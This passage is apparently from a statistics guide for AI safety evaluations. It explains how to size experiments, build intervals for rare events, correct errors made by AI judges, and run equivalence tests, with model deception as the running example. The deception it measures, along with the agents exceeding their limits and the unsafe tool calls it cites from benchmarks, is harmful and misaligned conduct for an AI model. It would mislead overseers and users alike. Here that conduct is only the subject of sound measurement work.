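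With very few runs, matching can reduce power because the t-test then estimates the noise from half as many numbers. In the example with 500 prompts, three separate runs per arm give 19% power. Three matched pairs give 22% if the correlation within pairs is 0.5, but only 14% if it is zero.

Researchers can also reduce the variation between runs. Verma found that a version of the model stored in four bits varied about a third as much between runs, which reduced the number of runs needed per arm from 56 to about seven. This helps only if the compressed model responds to the training method in the same way as the original. Changing the outcome measure can have a similar effect. Reveron-Fonseca needed nine seeds instead of 43 when the score was the average over all of training, but that score mixes how fast an agent learns with how well it performs at the end.

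Cheaper training runs can also provide an estimate of the variance between runs. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares new designs for language models at several sizes, but repeats the training with three seeds only at a small size, because doing so at every size would cost too much. Using that estimate for larger models assumes that they vary to a similar degree. However, *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) warns that as training data increases, the variance between runs can jump at some points instead of falling steadily.

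A single training run may give some information about how much results vary between runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that when a benchmark's score fluctuates more between the last few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) of one run, it also tends to vary more between runs with different initial weights (R² = 0.82) or data order (R² = 0.86). Comparing checkpoints takes almost no extra compute. Verma, however, warns against using the variation between checkpoints to calculate how many seeds are necessary. Both positions are reasonable, because a strong correlation across benchmarks can identify the noisy ones without showing that the two kinds of variation are the same size. The correlation also may not hold for fine-tuning or for measures of deception.

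Researchers will often still train large models only once per method. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated runs remain uncommon in comparisons of training methods for models with one to eight billion parameters. With one run per method, a researcher can at least assume a plausible standard deviation between runs and calculate how wide the interval for the method's effect would be, as in the four-point example.

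Reporting every run separately takes almost no extra work and lets readers see a collapse that an average would hide. It also lets later researchers combine runs from several studies, if the models, training settings and evaluations are similar enough. The report has to include failed runs. In the same study of orthogonality constraints, one of a method's three runs diverged (training broke down), and the paper states that the result is based on the other two. Without that statement, readers would take the average of the successful runs as the expected result of using the method.

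## Small evaluation sets, rare behaviours and imperfect judges

The formulas so far assume that observed rates scatter around the true rate in a bell curve and that the judge labels every answer correctly. The bell curve is a good approximation when an evaluation has hundreds of items and produces dozens of deceptive answers. Many safety evaluations have fewer, because items are expensive to build or the behaviour is rare. AI judges also mislabel some answers.

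### Intervals for small samples

Suppose a researcher can run only 50 items per arm and finds five deceptive answers in the untreated arm and none in the treated arm. The usual standard error for the treated arm is √(0 × 1/50), or zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 50 honest answers can't prove that a model never deceives. Bootstrapping gives the same interval, because every resample of the 50 honest answers also contains no deceptive ones. With one to three deceptive answers in 50, the usual interval extends below zero.

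Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often 95% confidence intervals based on the normal approximation miss the true rate. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation for large samples. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 items. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

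That figure is an average over all possible rates, and the interval is less reliable for rare behaviours. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 100 items contains no deceptive answers 13% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to the single point zero and excludes the true rate.

Other methods give more sensible intervals for the same data:

| Method | 5 deceptive answers in 50 | None in 50 |
|---|---|---|
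| Normal approximation | 1.7% to 18.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 4.3% to 21.4% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 3.3% to 21.8% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Beta posterior | 4.4% to 21.4% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

The 95% Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate. If the true rate were 5%, the standard error with 50 items would be 3.1 percentage points. An observed rate of zero is 1.6 standard errors below 5%, so the interval includes 5%. The upper limit is 7.1%, because zero is exactly 1.96 standard errors below that rate.

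The exact interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It contains every rate that would produce a count this low or lower at least 2.5% of the time and a count this high or higher at least 2.5% of the time. The Beta posterior is Bayesian and starts from a uniform prior, in which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After k deceptive answers in n items, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval is its middle 95%.

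Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Beta posterior, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. Their main simulations gave the Beta posterior an advantage, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal interval. They also simulated clustered items, and intervals based on clustered standard errors had the wrong coverage in small samples too. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

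### Fisher's exact test

To compare the two arms, the researcher can use Fisher's exact test, which also avoids the bell curve. Five of the 100 answers were deceptive. If the training method did nothing, any five of the 100 were equally likely to be the deceptive ones, so the chance that all five fell in the untreated arm is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.028

The opposite result, with all five cases of deception in the treated arm, is equally probable, so the two-sided p-value is 0.056. The result is not significant, even though deception fell from 10% to 0%. The normal approximation would have given p = 0.018.

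If the treated arm gives no deceptive answers, the untreated arm must give at least six for the difference to be significant. An untreated model with a true deception rate of 10% gives six or more in 50 items only 38% of the time, so the experiment would usually miss the effect even if the method eliminated deception completely.

Fisher's test is conservative. If both true rates were 5%, it would give a false positive in less than 1% of experiments of this size, because most possible results can't reach the threshold. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer comparing the two Beta posteriors. With uniform priors, these give a 98.7% probability that the treated model has the lower rate. That probability depends on priors that treat the two rates as unrelated, which is hard to defend for two versions of one model. When results are this close to the threshold, the choice of test can determine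 whether they are significant, so researchers should choose the test before seeing the data.

*PresenceBench* (2026) tests how well language models adapt to a user's state. Models that followed the benchmark's adaptation policy had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, compared with 1 in 72 for unmodified models. Fisher's test gave p = 0.116, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. The paper calls the result "hypothesis-generating" and does not claim that the policy makes models less safe. The result also doesn't show that the policy is safe, because the interval includes a 15-point increase in the failure rate.

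### What a result of zero incidents can show

For a single model with no incidents, there is a simple rule. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no incidents in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

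upper limit ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand drew doctors' attention to this "rule of three" in 1983. For 50 trials it gives 6%, close to the exact value of 5.8%. The table's limits of about 7% are higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the rule for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), during a boom in keyhole surgery when some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

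*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) judges the safety of an AI evaluation procedure by an upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate, rather than by the absence of observed false alarms. The procedure raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gave an exact upper limit of 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance.

A reader can apply the rule only if the developer reports the number of trials and what counts as one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Observing no incidents in 30 attempts at one task puts an upper limit of about 10% on the rate for that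 task but does not limit the rate for other tasks. A "0%" with no denominator is even less informative, since 4 incidents in 1,000 also round to 0%.

Bayesian results depend heavily on the prior when there are no events. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 50 honest answers, a uniform prior gives a mean estimated deception rate of 1.9%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 1.0%. The paper recommends a prior that reflects existing knowledge. A uniform prior implies an even chance that the model deceives more than half the time, which few researchers would believe of a rare behaviour. If results from earlier models support a prior that averages 1%, the 95% upper limit is 3.0% before the experiment and 2.0% after it. Most of the reassurance then comes from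 the earlier models, so the researcher should report the prior along with the result.

### Bounding one rate and comparing two

A test that finds no harmful answers can show that a model's rate of harmful answers is low without showing that it is lower than another model's. Suppose an old model gives three harmful answers to 520 prompts and a new one gives none. The new model's rate is below about 0.57% with 95% confidence, which may be all that a company needs to know. But Fisher's test for the difference gives p = 0.25, so the experiment provides little evidence that the new model is safer.

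Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, makes this distinction for the eight safety suites whose power calculations appeared earlier. None of them reached 80% power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1%, and the smallest had only 14.9%, but many can still show that one model's rate is below 1%. The table gives the probability that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answers at all:

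| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

These values are (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 1% harm rate would give no harmful answers to 520 prompts in only about one of every 190 attempts, so that result is strong evidence against a 1% rate. It is almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%, because a model with that rate would produce it 95% of the time. To keep the chance of finding no harmful answers below 5%, an evaluation needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, and none has 2,995.

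The suites do not all measure the same thing. The smallest, XSTest, uses its 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses harmless requests. Kaur acknowledges that comparing the suites on one scale is a simplification.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 520 prompts came from 26 templates and every prompt from a template always had the same outcome, there would be only 26 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 10.9% instead of 0.57%. With real templates, outcomes are partly correlated, so the limit lies between these two values. A human attacker who adapts each attempt to the previous answers is an extreme case of dependence, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

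Anthropic said in its report on Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The share of responses that are harmful matters most to users, because they receive individual responses, and it can't be calculated from the published count.

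Finally, the limit applies only to prompts like those in the evaluation. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The difference is partly by design, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. It is unknown how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. A researcher who finds no harmful responses on them can't put a limit on the harm rate in deployment without some reason to think the model behaves similarly there.

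### How a judge's mistakes shrink the effect

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, suggests asking two questions about a report of zero events: how many patients the study followed and for how long, and how thoroughly it looked for harm. In AI evaluations, the thoroughness depends largely on the judge. A judge's sensitivity is the share of deceptive answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest answers that it passes. If the true deception rate is p, the judge flags

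p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

of the answers. The second term is the false alarms. Subtracting one arm's rate from the other's gives

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

provided that the judge has the same error rates in both arms. Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's J.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, so that J is 0.75. In the untreated arm, where the true rate is 20%, it misses 4 points of deception and adds 4 points of false alarms. It therefore reports exactly 20%, and checking that total alone would not reveal the errors. In the treated arm, where the true rate is 15%, it reports 16.25%. The measured fall is 3.75 points instead of five, so 80% power requires about 1,650 items per arm instead of 903. With 903, the power is 54%.

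Papers often report how frequently the judge agrees with people, which is not enough to calculate J. For example, *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark of deception in software development, chose its judge from three candidates by comparing their labels with human labels on 100 responses. The best agreed with the humans on 94%. If 20% of responses are deceptive, a judge with 94% agreement could have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 100%, or a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92.5%.

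The two judges would require about the same number of items in the running example, but very different numbers for a rare behaviour. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires 4,670 items per arm with a perfect judge, about 6,700 with the judge that raises no false alarms, and about 55,000 with the judge that catches every case. With that last judge, almost nine out of ten flags in the untreated arm would be false alarms, which would make the difference much harder to detect. When the behaviour is rare, it is therefore worth having a person read every flagged answer, because this removes the false alarms and leaves missed cases as the only errors.

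*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports the figures that a power calculation needs. Its judge correctly classified 88.9% of the deceptive responses and 88.6% of the others, measured against human majority labels. With these values, the running example would need about 1,950 items per arm. The judge's accuracy may be slightly overstated, because the comparison left out responses that people found unclear. The paper also reports that 94.4% of the judge's flags were correct, but that figure depends on how common deception was in the sample. If 20% of responses were deceptive, only about two-thirds of the same judge's flags would be correct.

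### When the judge makes different mistakes in each arm

If a judge has the same error rates in both arms, its errors shrink the measured difference between them but don't create one. Different error rates are more dangerous because they bias the result, and collecting more items makes the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

Suppose the training method leaves the true deception rate at 20% but makes the lies subtler, so that the judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60% in the treated arm. The measured rate is then 20% in the control arm and 16% in the treated arm, and with 10,000 items per arm this false improvement is more than seven standard errors from zero. The bias can also produce a null result. Suppose the method cuts true deception from 20% to 15% but also makes honest answers more hesitant, so that the judge misclassifies more of them as deceptive. If its specificity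 falls from 95% to about 90.6% while its sensitivity stays at 80%, the measured rate is 20% in both arms.

An intervention meant to change how a model talks could easily affect a judge in this way. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that the consistency of AI judges varied with the safety criterion and could also depend on the language and style of the text. The judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on subtler ones such as bad financial advice, and deception is often subtle too.

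Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a judge's errors can distort a comparison. The study used AI judges to compare two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions with known answers, so the true difference in accuracy was known. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but one judge's raw labels showed it as 12.7 points worse, with an interval from −17.3 to −7.9. That judge could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones (J = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (J = 0.38). In mathematics, where the judge's error rates were more alike for the two models, the raw labels still showed a significant difference of 4.6 points, although the models were practically equal.

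*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a similar problem in economics. A language model labelled job advertisements as remote or not, and it tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. A check of the jobs labelled "remote" found nothing wrong, because the missed jobs were among those labelled "not remote". These errors made the estimated pay gap nearly 40% too small. A researcher who checks only the answers that a judge has flagged as deceptive can make the same mistake.

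### Correcting the result with human labels

The remedy is to have people label some of the answers and use those labels to correct the judge's rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the treated arm, this is (0.1625 − 0.05)/0.75, which recovers the true rate of 15%. The human labels give only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so the interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates as well as the usual noise from items. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals from the judge's raw labels almost never contained it, except at a few rates.

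An alternative is prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's rate over all answers and adds the human rate minus the judge's rate in the human-labelled subset. If the judge flags 16% of all answers and 17% of the subset as deceptive, and people flag 15% of the subset, the corrected rate is 16 + (15 − 17), or 14%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

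Human labels remain the main expense with either method. Suppose judge labels are free and unlimited in the running example, and people label a random subset in each arm. Reaching 80% power then takes about 750 human labels per arm with the sensitivity-and-specificity formula, about 410 with PPI++, and 903 with no judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches more generally, and according to Fiedler it also found PPI++ more efficient for yes-or-no outcomes.

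There is some disagreement about which correction is safer. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the human-labelled set has a different true rate from the evaluation. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, their formula avoids this bias and lets researchers reuse one set of labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison these rates differed between the two models, and applying one set of error rates to both moved the estimate from −12.7 to −33.0 points, further from the true +4.8. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated the difference, at +14.9 points.

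For a trial of a training method, the safest design is to have people label a random subset of each arm's answers without knowing which arm an answer came from or how the judge rated it. In simulations with judge bias that differed between arms, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that uncorrected tests on a seven-point scale could have false positive rates above 90%. Tests corrected with human labels had an average false positive rate of 4.7%.

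Correcting for the judge's errors works poorly when the behaviour is rare. If people check 100 honest answers and the judge has flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. If the judge then flags 2% of answers in the experiment, all of those flags might be false alarms. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, handles this sensibly. It treats the violations that software can verify as a lower bound, adds the judge's flags for its main estimate, and reports the error-corrected rate only to check how much the result depends on the judge.

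Human labels can also help show that one model's rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) combine a small human-labelled set with a large judge-labelled one, and require stronger evidence to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is 25%, with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and the same judge as before. A model would pass if its corrected rate were below about 19%. With the human labels alone, the rate would have to be below about 18%, so the 10,000 judge labels add very little. If the researcher knew the judge's error rates exactly, any rate below 24% would pass.

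All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but human labellers sometimes disagree. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, two researchers using the same criteria initially agreed on 92% of one type of response and 90% of the other. A second AI judge is an even weaker reference, because two AI judges can share a mistake. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) adds that when judges disagree, the choice of judge is a source of error that more items can't reduce, just as more items can't make up for too few training runs.

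### Floors and ceilings

An intervention can't visibly lower a rate that is already close to zero. If the untreated model deceives on 2% of items and each arm has 100 items, the expected number of deceptive answers in the untreated arm is two. Fisher's test gives a significant result only if there are at least six, even when the treated arm has none. A method that eliminated deception would therefore have about a 1.5% chance of a significant result. Some trials of inoculation prompting have this problem, because the models rarely misbehaved even without the intervention.

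To have an 80% chance of seeing at least six deceptive answers in the untreated arm, the expected number has to be about eight. Detecting the complete elimination of a behaviour therefore requires about 800 items per arm if its rate is 1%, and about 8,000 if its rate is 0.1%. Detecting a partial reduction requires many more. Researchers can find out whether their evaluation set is too small by evaluating the untreated model before they train anything.

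A judge's false alarms keep the measured rate of deception above zero even when the model never deceives. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5% of such a model's answers, and a reader may mistake these for deception that the training failed to remove.

Some measures leave no room for improvement. *R2A-Sales* (2026) tests whether AI sales agents follow the rules that apply to them. All 12 configurations scored close to the maximum on static compliance tests, but they often failed to act safely while pursuing a sale, even when they knew the relevant rule. A training method that fixed this failure would produce a null result on the static tests. Ceilings can also hide a loss of capability. If a model can solve problems much harder than those in a benchmark, a safeguard could weaken it considerably before its score fell.

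One solution is to use items that provoke the behaviour more often, though the result then applies to those items and may not hold for ordinary use. Selecting items by the untreated model's answers can also make training look more effective than it was. Suppose a model deceives at random on 20% of attempts at every item, and the researcher tests each item once and keeps only those on which it deceived. The observed rate on the selected items is 100%, but it would fall to about 20% if the same model answered them again. Comparing the treated model's new answers with the untreated model's original ones would therefore show a large improvement even if the training did nothing. To avoid this, both models need to give new answers to the selected items.

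## Equivalence tests and how to support a claim of no effect

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data can reject a difference of zero. A researcher who wants to claim that a training method makes no real difference needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can reject every difference large enough to matter. The researcher first sets an equivalence margin, the limits within which a difference counts as negligible, based on the smallest worthwhile effect. In the running example, the margin is five percentage points in either direction.

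### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). Donald Schuirmann described it in 1987 as a way to judge whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent, and Daniël Lakens explained it to psychologists in a 2017 primer. The null hypothesis of one test is that the method cuts deception by five points or more, and the null hypothesis of the other is that it raises deception by five points or more. Each test uses a threshold of 0.05, and the researcher can claim equivalence only after rejecting both hypotheses.

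Suppose an experiment with about 1,400 items per arm estimates a one-point reduction, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The estimate lies 4/1.5 = 2.67 standard errors from a five-point reduction (p = 0.004) and 6/1.5 = 4 standard errors from a five-point increase (p = 0.00003). Both tests reject, so the result supports equivalence. With about 350 items per arm, the same estimate has a standard error of 3 points, and the distances shrink to 1.33 and 2 standard errors (p = 0.09 and 0.02). The test against a five-point reduction no longer rejects, so the researcher can't claim equivalence.

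A shortcut that gives the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the estimate, lies entirely inside the margin. The interval runs from −1.5 to +3.5 points for the larger experiment and from −3.9 to +5.9 for the smaller one. It is a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% risk of error, which leaves 5% outside the interval at each end. The true difference can't be beyond both limits of the margin at once, so the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%.

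The ordinary test of zero difference gives p = 0.50 for the larger experiment and p = 0.74 for the smaller. Anyone who treats a high p-value as support for "no effect" would therefore prefer the smaller experiment, even though it shows less.

Schuirmann compared TOST with the "power approach", which counts a non-significant result from a powerful test as evidence of no effect. Hoenig and Heisey reject this reasoning. The two earlier non-significant results with 900 items per arm show the difference between the methods. The result with 180 and 171 deceptive answers passes the equivalence test, with a 90% interval of −2.1 to +4.1 points, but the result with 180 and 149 fails, with an interval of +0.5 to +6.4 points.

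### Four possible outcomes

A researcher can run the ordinary test and the equivalence test on the same data, which gives four possible outcomes. In this table the margin is five points and positive numbers are reductions in deception:

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval (compare with zero) | 90% interval (compare with ±5) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.1 to 8.9 | 3.5 to 8.5 | Different |
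| 1 | 1.5 | −1.9 to 3.9 | −1.5 to 3.5 | Equivalent |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Different and equivalent |
| 1 | 3 | −4.9 to 6.9 | −3.9 to 5.9 | Inconclusive |

A "different" result may still be too small to be worthwhile. In the top row, the method reduces deception, but possibly by less than five points. To show that the reduction is worthwhile, the researcher would need an interval entirely above five.

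A result is "different and equivalent" when the effect is real but too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports such a result. The study altered the internal activity of language models, asked them whether anything had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham trials in which nothing had. Success was measured by AUROC, here the probability that a trial with a real change gets a higher score than a sham trial, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was about 0.5007. A related measure of discrimination, which is zero for guessing, was 0.0039, with a 95% interval from 0.0017 to 0.0062. The difference from guessing is statistically significant, but the equivalence test puts the models' advantage below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC.

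Inconclusive results are probably the most common of the four outcomes in some fields. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed language model and its original on one benchmark task, and applied a difference test and an equivalence test with a margin of two points. Only 121 comparisons (7%) passed the equivalence test and 390 (23%) showed a significant difference, while 1,207 (71%) did neither. These counts suggest that about 11 did both. More than three-quarters of the comparisons come from MMLU, a knowledge test split into 57 subjects, many with few questions.

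One of Singh's MMLU comparisons shows that identical scores can be weak evidence of equivalence. The original and compressed models each answered 85 of 198 questions correctly, but 34 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. With that much disagreement, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy extends almost seven percentage points to either side of zero. The comparison would therefore fail an equivalence test even with a five-point margin, although the observed difference is exactly zero.

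### Three claims that need different tests

"No effect" can mean several things. One is that the training method makes no material difference in either direction. A researcher might need to show this when deciding whether two versions of a model are interchangeable in later experiments, and it requires the full equivalence test.

Deciding to drop the method requires less evidence than showing equivalence. The researcher only has to show that any benefit is too small to be worthwhile, so the upper end of the 90% interval must be below five points and the lower end doesn't matter. If the estimate is a six-point increase in deception with a standard error of two points, the interval for the benefit runs from −9.3 to −2.7 points. This result clearly fails the equivalence test, but it strongly supports dropping the method.

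A claim that a safeguard doesn't materially harm capability is also one-sided, but it concerns a loss. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority claim. To test it, the researcher sets the largest acceptable loss and checks that the interval excludes anything worse. Medical researchers use this method to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one, or better.

An observed loss within the limit does not by itself show that the true loss is within it. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied interventions on a model's internal activity that change how often it makes unsafe tool calls. They ruled out any intervention strength that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool use by more than five points in a set of 86 cases. If the treated model failed four or five cases that the original got right, and improved on none, the observed loss would be about five points,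 but the true loss could be as much as nine. Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that passing their checks on response quality does not establish non-inferiority.

The final evaluation had 914 cases, which gives a much more precise estimate. One intervention that reduced unsafe calls made 35 correct responses incorrect and 12 incorrect responses correct, a net loss of 2.5 percentage points. If the cases are independent, the 90% interval for the loss runs from 1.3 to 3.7 points. The intervention therefore harms capability somewhat, but it is non-inferior with a five-point margin. With a three-point margin, the result would be inconclusive.

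### Sample sizes for each claim

The number of items for an equivalence test follows from the same reasoning as an ordinary power calculation. To pass, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. If the true difference is zero, the estimate can fail by being too high or too low, so for 80% power each kind of failure may happen only 10% of the time. In a bell curve, 10% of the area lies more than 1.28 standard errors above the centre, and another 10% lies more than 1.28 below it. The margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, which gives

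n per arm = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

With a deception rate of 20% in both arms and a margin of five points, n is about 1,096.

A one-sided test of the claim that any benefit is too small to be worthwhile can fail only if the estimate is too high, and the allowed chance of that is 20%. The second number is then 0.84, and n falls to about 791. A non-inferiority test on a benchmark where both models score 80% needs the same n if the largest acceptable loss is five points, and about 4,950 if it is two points.

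These figures assume a true difference of zero. If the method has a small effect, the true difference is closer to one limit and the number of items changes:

| True effect of the method | Items per arm to show the effect is negligible either way | Items per arm to show the benefit is smaller than worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rises by 2 points | 2,280 | 420 |
| No change | 1,096 | 791 |
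| Deception falls by 1 point | 1,270 | 1,210 |
| Deception falls by 2.5 points | 3,010 | 3,010 |

A researcher who expects a small benefit should therefore plan for more than 791 items. A harmful method is much easier to rule out.

An experiment with 903 items per arm has 80% power to detect a five-point reduction. If the method does nothing, the same experiment has an 84% chance of showing that any benefit is too small to be worthwhile and a 69% chance of showing equivalence. With fewer than about 346 items per arm, an experiment can't show equivalence whatever the result, because the 90% interval is too wide to fit inside the margin. The experiment with a standard error of 3 points is just above this minimum size, and would have shown equivalence only if its estimate had been within 0.07 points of zero.

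Equivalence and one-sided tests need the same adjustments for paired items and variation between training runs as other tests. If both models answer the same items, the discordance rate replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. With 15% discordance, the equivalence test needs about 514 items and the one-sided test about 371. If the claim is about the training method and not just two models, the standard error must include the variation between runs. With a standard deviation of four points between runs and 500 prompts per run, showing equivalence takes about 14 runs per arm.

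### Justifying a margin

A test with a very wide margin is easy to pass and shows little, so readers need to know how the margin was chosen. The best basis is the decision that depends on the result. The team in the earlier example would adopt a new method for a five-point fall in deception but not for a two-point fall, so its smallest worthwhile effect is between two and five points. If the team would adopt the method for a three-point fall, the margin should be three points, and the one-sided test needs about 2,200 items per arm instead of 791.

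The margin also has to suit the rate of the behaviour. A five-point margin is a quarter of a 20% deception rate. But if a model deceives only 4% of the time, even a method that eliminated deception would change the rate by less than five points, so its effect would count as negligible.

The margin for comparing two interventions should be well below the effect of either one. Bonás and colleagues used a margin of seven points to compare two ways of estimating the same intervention, but for one of their models, the interventions changed the rate of unsafe calls by only about six or seven points. With that margin, an intervention that did nothing to that model could have counted as equivalent to one that worked. This was ruled out only because the intervals for that model were narrow enough.

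Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose a developer adds five safeguards in turn, each causing a loss of just under two points. Each new version could be shown to be non-inferior to the previous one with a two-point margin, even though the total loss is nearly ten points. Comparing each new version with the original model as well as the previous one would reveal the total loss.

The number of items determines how narrow a margin the experiment can test, but the researcher should choose the margin based on how large a loss is acceptable. If the experiment is too small to test that margin, the researcher should expect an inconclusive result and say so in advance.

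### Margins chosen after seeing the results

The 5% limit on false claims of equivalence holds only if the researcher fixes the margin before seeing the data. A researcher who chooses the margin afterwards can always pass the test by picking one larger than the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. The inconclusive experiment above, with an interval from −3.9 to +5.9 points, could then be reported as showing "equivalence within six points".

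The interval is still valid. The researcher can say that the data exclude effects of six points or more. This bounds the effect and leaves readers to decide whether smaller effects matter. Three papers from 2026 make this distinction explicit.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when an AI judge is replaced by a newer version. For their null results, they report the smallest margin that each result would pass, and call these margins "exclusion bounds", not declarations of equivalence, because they come from the data. Two of the results show why the size of the bound matters:

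| Question | Estimate | 95% interval | Effects excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does giving both judges the same facts narrow the gap between their scores? | 0.060 | −0.039 to 0.158 | 0.143 or more |
| Does a summary of each proposal's known flaws narrow the gap more than a mismatched one, for one pair of judges? | −0.082 | −0.493 to 0.329 | 0.427 or more |

All figures are in standard deviations of the scores. Neither result is significant. The first rules out all but fairly small effects, but Zhang and Yang call the second inconclusive because a bound of 0.427 is too wide to be useful. They also warn that effects smaller than a bound could build up over repeated rounds of automated research.

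In *PRISM*, Bonás and colleagues found no significant difference between the two ways of estimating the intervention, and noted that this showed neither superiority nor equivalence. They then tested for equivalence with a seven-point margin, which a reviewer had suggested. They say they introduced the margin after seeing the main results and had no independent reason to consider seven points negligible. All five comparisons passed, using 98% intervals to allow for the five tests. The interval that reached farthest from zero ran from −5.5 to +1.8 points, so only four of the five would have passed with a five-point margin. The paper gives the intervals, so readers can apply their own margin.

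Ferrara also reports the tightest bound the data support, and argues that this avoids having to choose a margin. Someone still has to judge whether the bound is small enough. That is easy here, because an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point would put only about one more case in a thousand in the right order, which no monitoring system could use. A bound this tight would fall within almost any margin a researcher might have set in advance.

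However, the bound is less general than it looks, because the 11,216 pairs came from only two models. A separate experiment covered all eight models but had only 508 pairs, and its estimates for individual models were very uncertain. The result also depends on how the study treats answers its software couldn't read. The main analysis drops them, but counting them as reports of no change moves the discrimination measure from 0.0039 to −0.1217. The models still don't do better than guessing, so the practical conclusion is the same, but the uncertainty about scoring is far greater than the interval indicates.

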